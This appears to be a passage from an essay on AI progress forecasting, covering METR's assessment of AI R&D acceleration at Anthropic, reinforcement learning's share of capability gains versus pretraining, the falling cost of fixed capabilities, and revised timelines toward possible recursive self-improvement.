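METR examined that possibility at Anthropic in October 2026. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI doing AI research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check this properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted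 most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it could be interpreted in several ways.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that some of the acceleration came from AI progress becoming easier rather than from extra research effort, and gives RL as his example. He also thinks a shortage of compute for experiments could still slow research later, particularly if some algorithms work only at a large scale. Compute would then limit progress, as Ord worried, though in a different way.

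### What reinforcement learning contributed

RL probably deserves a large share of the credit for progress up to late 2025. Kaplan's comparison of loss with Anthropic's own capabilities index, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports it, includes these models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capabilities index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
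| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 had clearly better pretraining than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Scores rose 15.5 points from GPT-4o to o1, then 6.5 points from o1 to o3 with ten times as much RL and, again, longer reasoning. That fits the view that the first use of RL brought unusually large gains for the compute used, although OpenAI's methods also changed between o1 and o3.

Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had almost the same loss, while their index scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. This supports Ord's assumption, in an earlier comparison of Sonnet 3.6 and 3.7, that Anthropic hadn't much improved the base model between them.

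Epoch AI found that the best score on its own index grew almost twice as fast in the two years to late 2025 as in the two years before. It links the speedup to reasoning models and RL. The timing matches only roughly, since the estimated start of the speedup is April 2024, five months before OpenAI announced o1. An estimate based on a few dozen models could easily be off by several months.

The pattern of gains across tasks is better evidence of RL's influence. RL works best where a program can check the answer, and progress has been fastest there. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration it measured may not extend to tasks that are hard to verify. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people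 at scoring philosophical arguments. These results fit fairly well with Ord's earlier guess that RL would improve models a lot in the fields they practise and less in others.

Developers disagree about how much credit pretraining and RL each deserve. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), describes methods other than pretraining as mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from learning to predict text. Kaplan stresses that RL teaches models what prediction misses, such as how to solve science problems and write code. These positions are compatible if better pretraining makes RL more productive, as it did in the chess experiments by Shen and colleagues. In that case, RL could look very productive in 2026 largely because the base models had improved.

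Models have become better at solving problems without writing out any reasoning, and this ability seems to come mainly from pretraining. Epoch AI observes that RL doesn't seem to drive it, and *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, found that it closely tracks improvements in pretraining. This matters for Ord's forecast because a model that does more within each token needs fewer tokens, and so less inference compute, for the same problem.

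RL may also have contributed indirectly. Companies use RL to train the coding agents that now help with their research. If those agents sped up work on data and pretraining algorithms, part of the recent fall in loss is due to RL. No scaling chart would show this contribution, including one that plots maths exam scores against RL compute.

### The price of a fixed capability

Ord expected inference costs to rise by orders of magnitude, but the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability has fallen quickly. In the eight months to December 2025, the number of output tokens needed to score about 27% on FrontierMath fell from 43 million to 5 million. Because GPT-5.2 costs more per token than o4-mini, the total cost fell only about threefold, equivalent to about fivefold a year.

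That is the slower end of Epoch AI's rough range, in which the cost of doing a given job with AI falls five- to tenfold a year. In its example, a job that costs $50,000 when AI can first do it would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two at the faster rate, or $10,000 and then $2,000 at the slower rate.

The price falls because developers train small models to imitate the reasoning of large ones, make models reason more concisely, and find ways to generate each token with less computation. New processors also make each operation cheaper.

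More RL is probably only part of the reason FrontierMath took fewer tokens. By Ord's rule, ten times more RL compute lets a model reach the same score with about a third of the tokens. Cutting tokens from 43 million to 5 million would then take about 74 times more RL compute. That much growth in eight months isn't impossible, but o4-mini was also a small model, and a larger one would probably need fewer tokens anyway.

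Epoch AI doubts that prices can fall this fast indefinitely. Models below some size may not work well as general agents, however developers train them. Small models trained to imitate large ones also seem more brittle and tend to do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use, so the measured fall in cost may overstate the real one.

A falling price for old capabilities is compatible with a rising price for new ones. Suppose the newest capability costs $100 per task at first, each year's new capability costs three times as much at launch as the last, and the price of any given capability falls fivefold a year:

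| Year | Newest capability | Last year's newest | The original capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | – | $100 |
| 1 | $300 | $20 | $20 |
| 2 | $900 | $60 | $4 |
| 3 | $2,700 | $180 | $0.80 |

A company that needs AI for the same task every year soon pays almost nothing for it. A company that always wants the newest capability pays three times more every year. Staying a year behind leads to the same yearly increase, but from a much lower starting cost. Ord was writing about the newest models, and in a later essay he examined how the cost of running them on METR's tasks had changed as the tasks got longer. Epoch AI objects that his analysis includes only models that were the best available when they came out, so it doesn't show how cheap the same ability later becomes.

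Prices at the frontier rose in at least one important case. Claude Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, probably because it is a larger model. Ord had instead expected users to pay for longer reasoning, because he thought bigger pretrained models were no longer an option.

### Revised expectations

Dwarkesh Patel, who had extended Ord's argument about information, changed his forecast in November 2026. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he wrote that earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of AI's progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

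Patel could change his forecast without giving up the information argument. An episode with a pass-or-fail reward still supplies at most one bit. But computers can check many answers in mathematics, so fast progress there is weaker evidence about fields where answers can't be checked this way. His new forecast for experts in every field therefore depends more on AI research itself speeding up, or on skills carrying over, than on any results RL has produced so far outside checkable work.

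Ord has since studied the mathematics of this feedback loop, in which AI systems help to improve AI. He concludes that under certain conditions it might produce an intelligence explosion, in which capabilities escalate rapidly. Such an explosion could happen even if the RL slope stayed as shallow as he estimated, provided AI researchers kept finding ways to get more from the same compute. Ord has also argued that nobody knows when AI will transform the world, and that people should plan for a wide range of dates.
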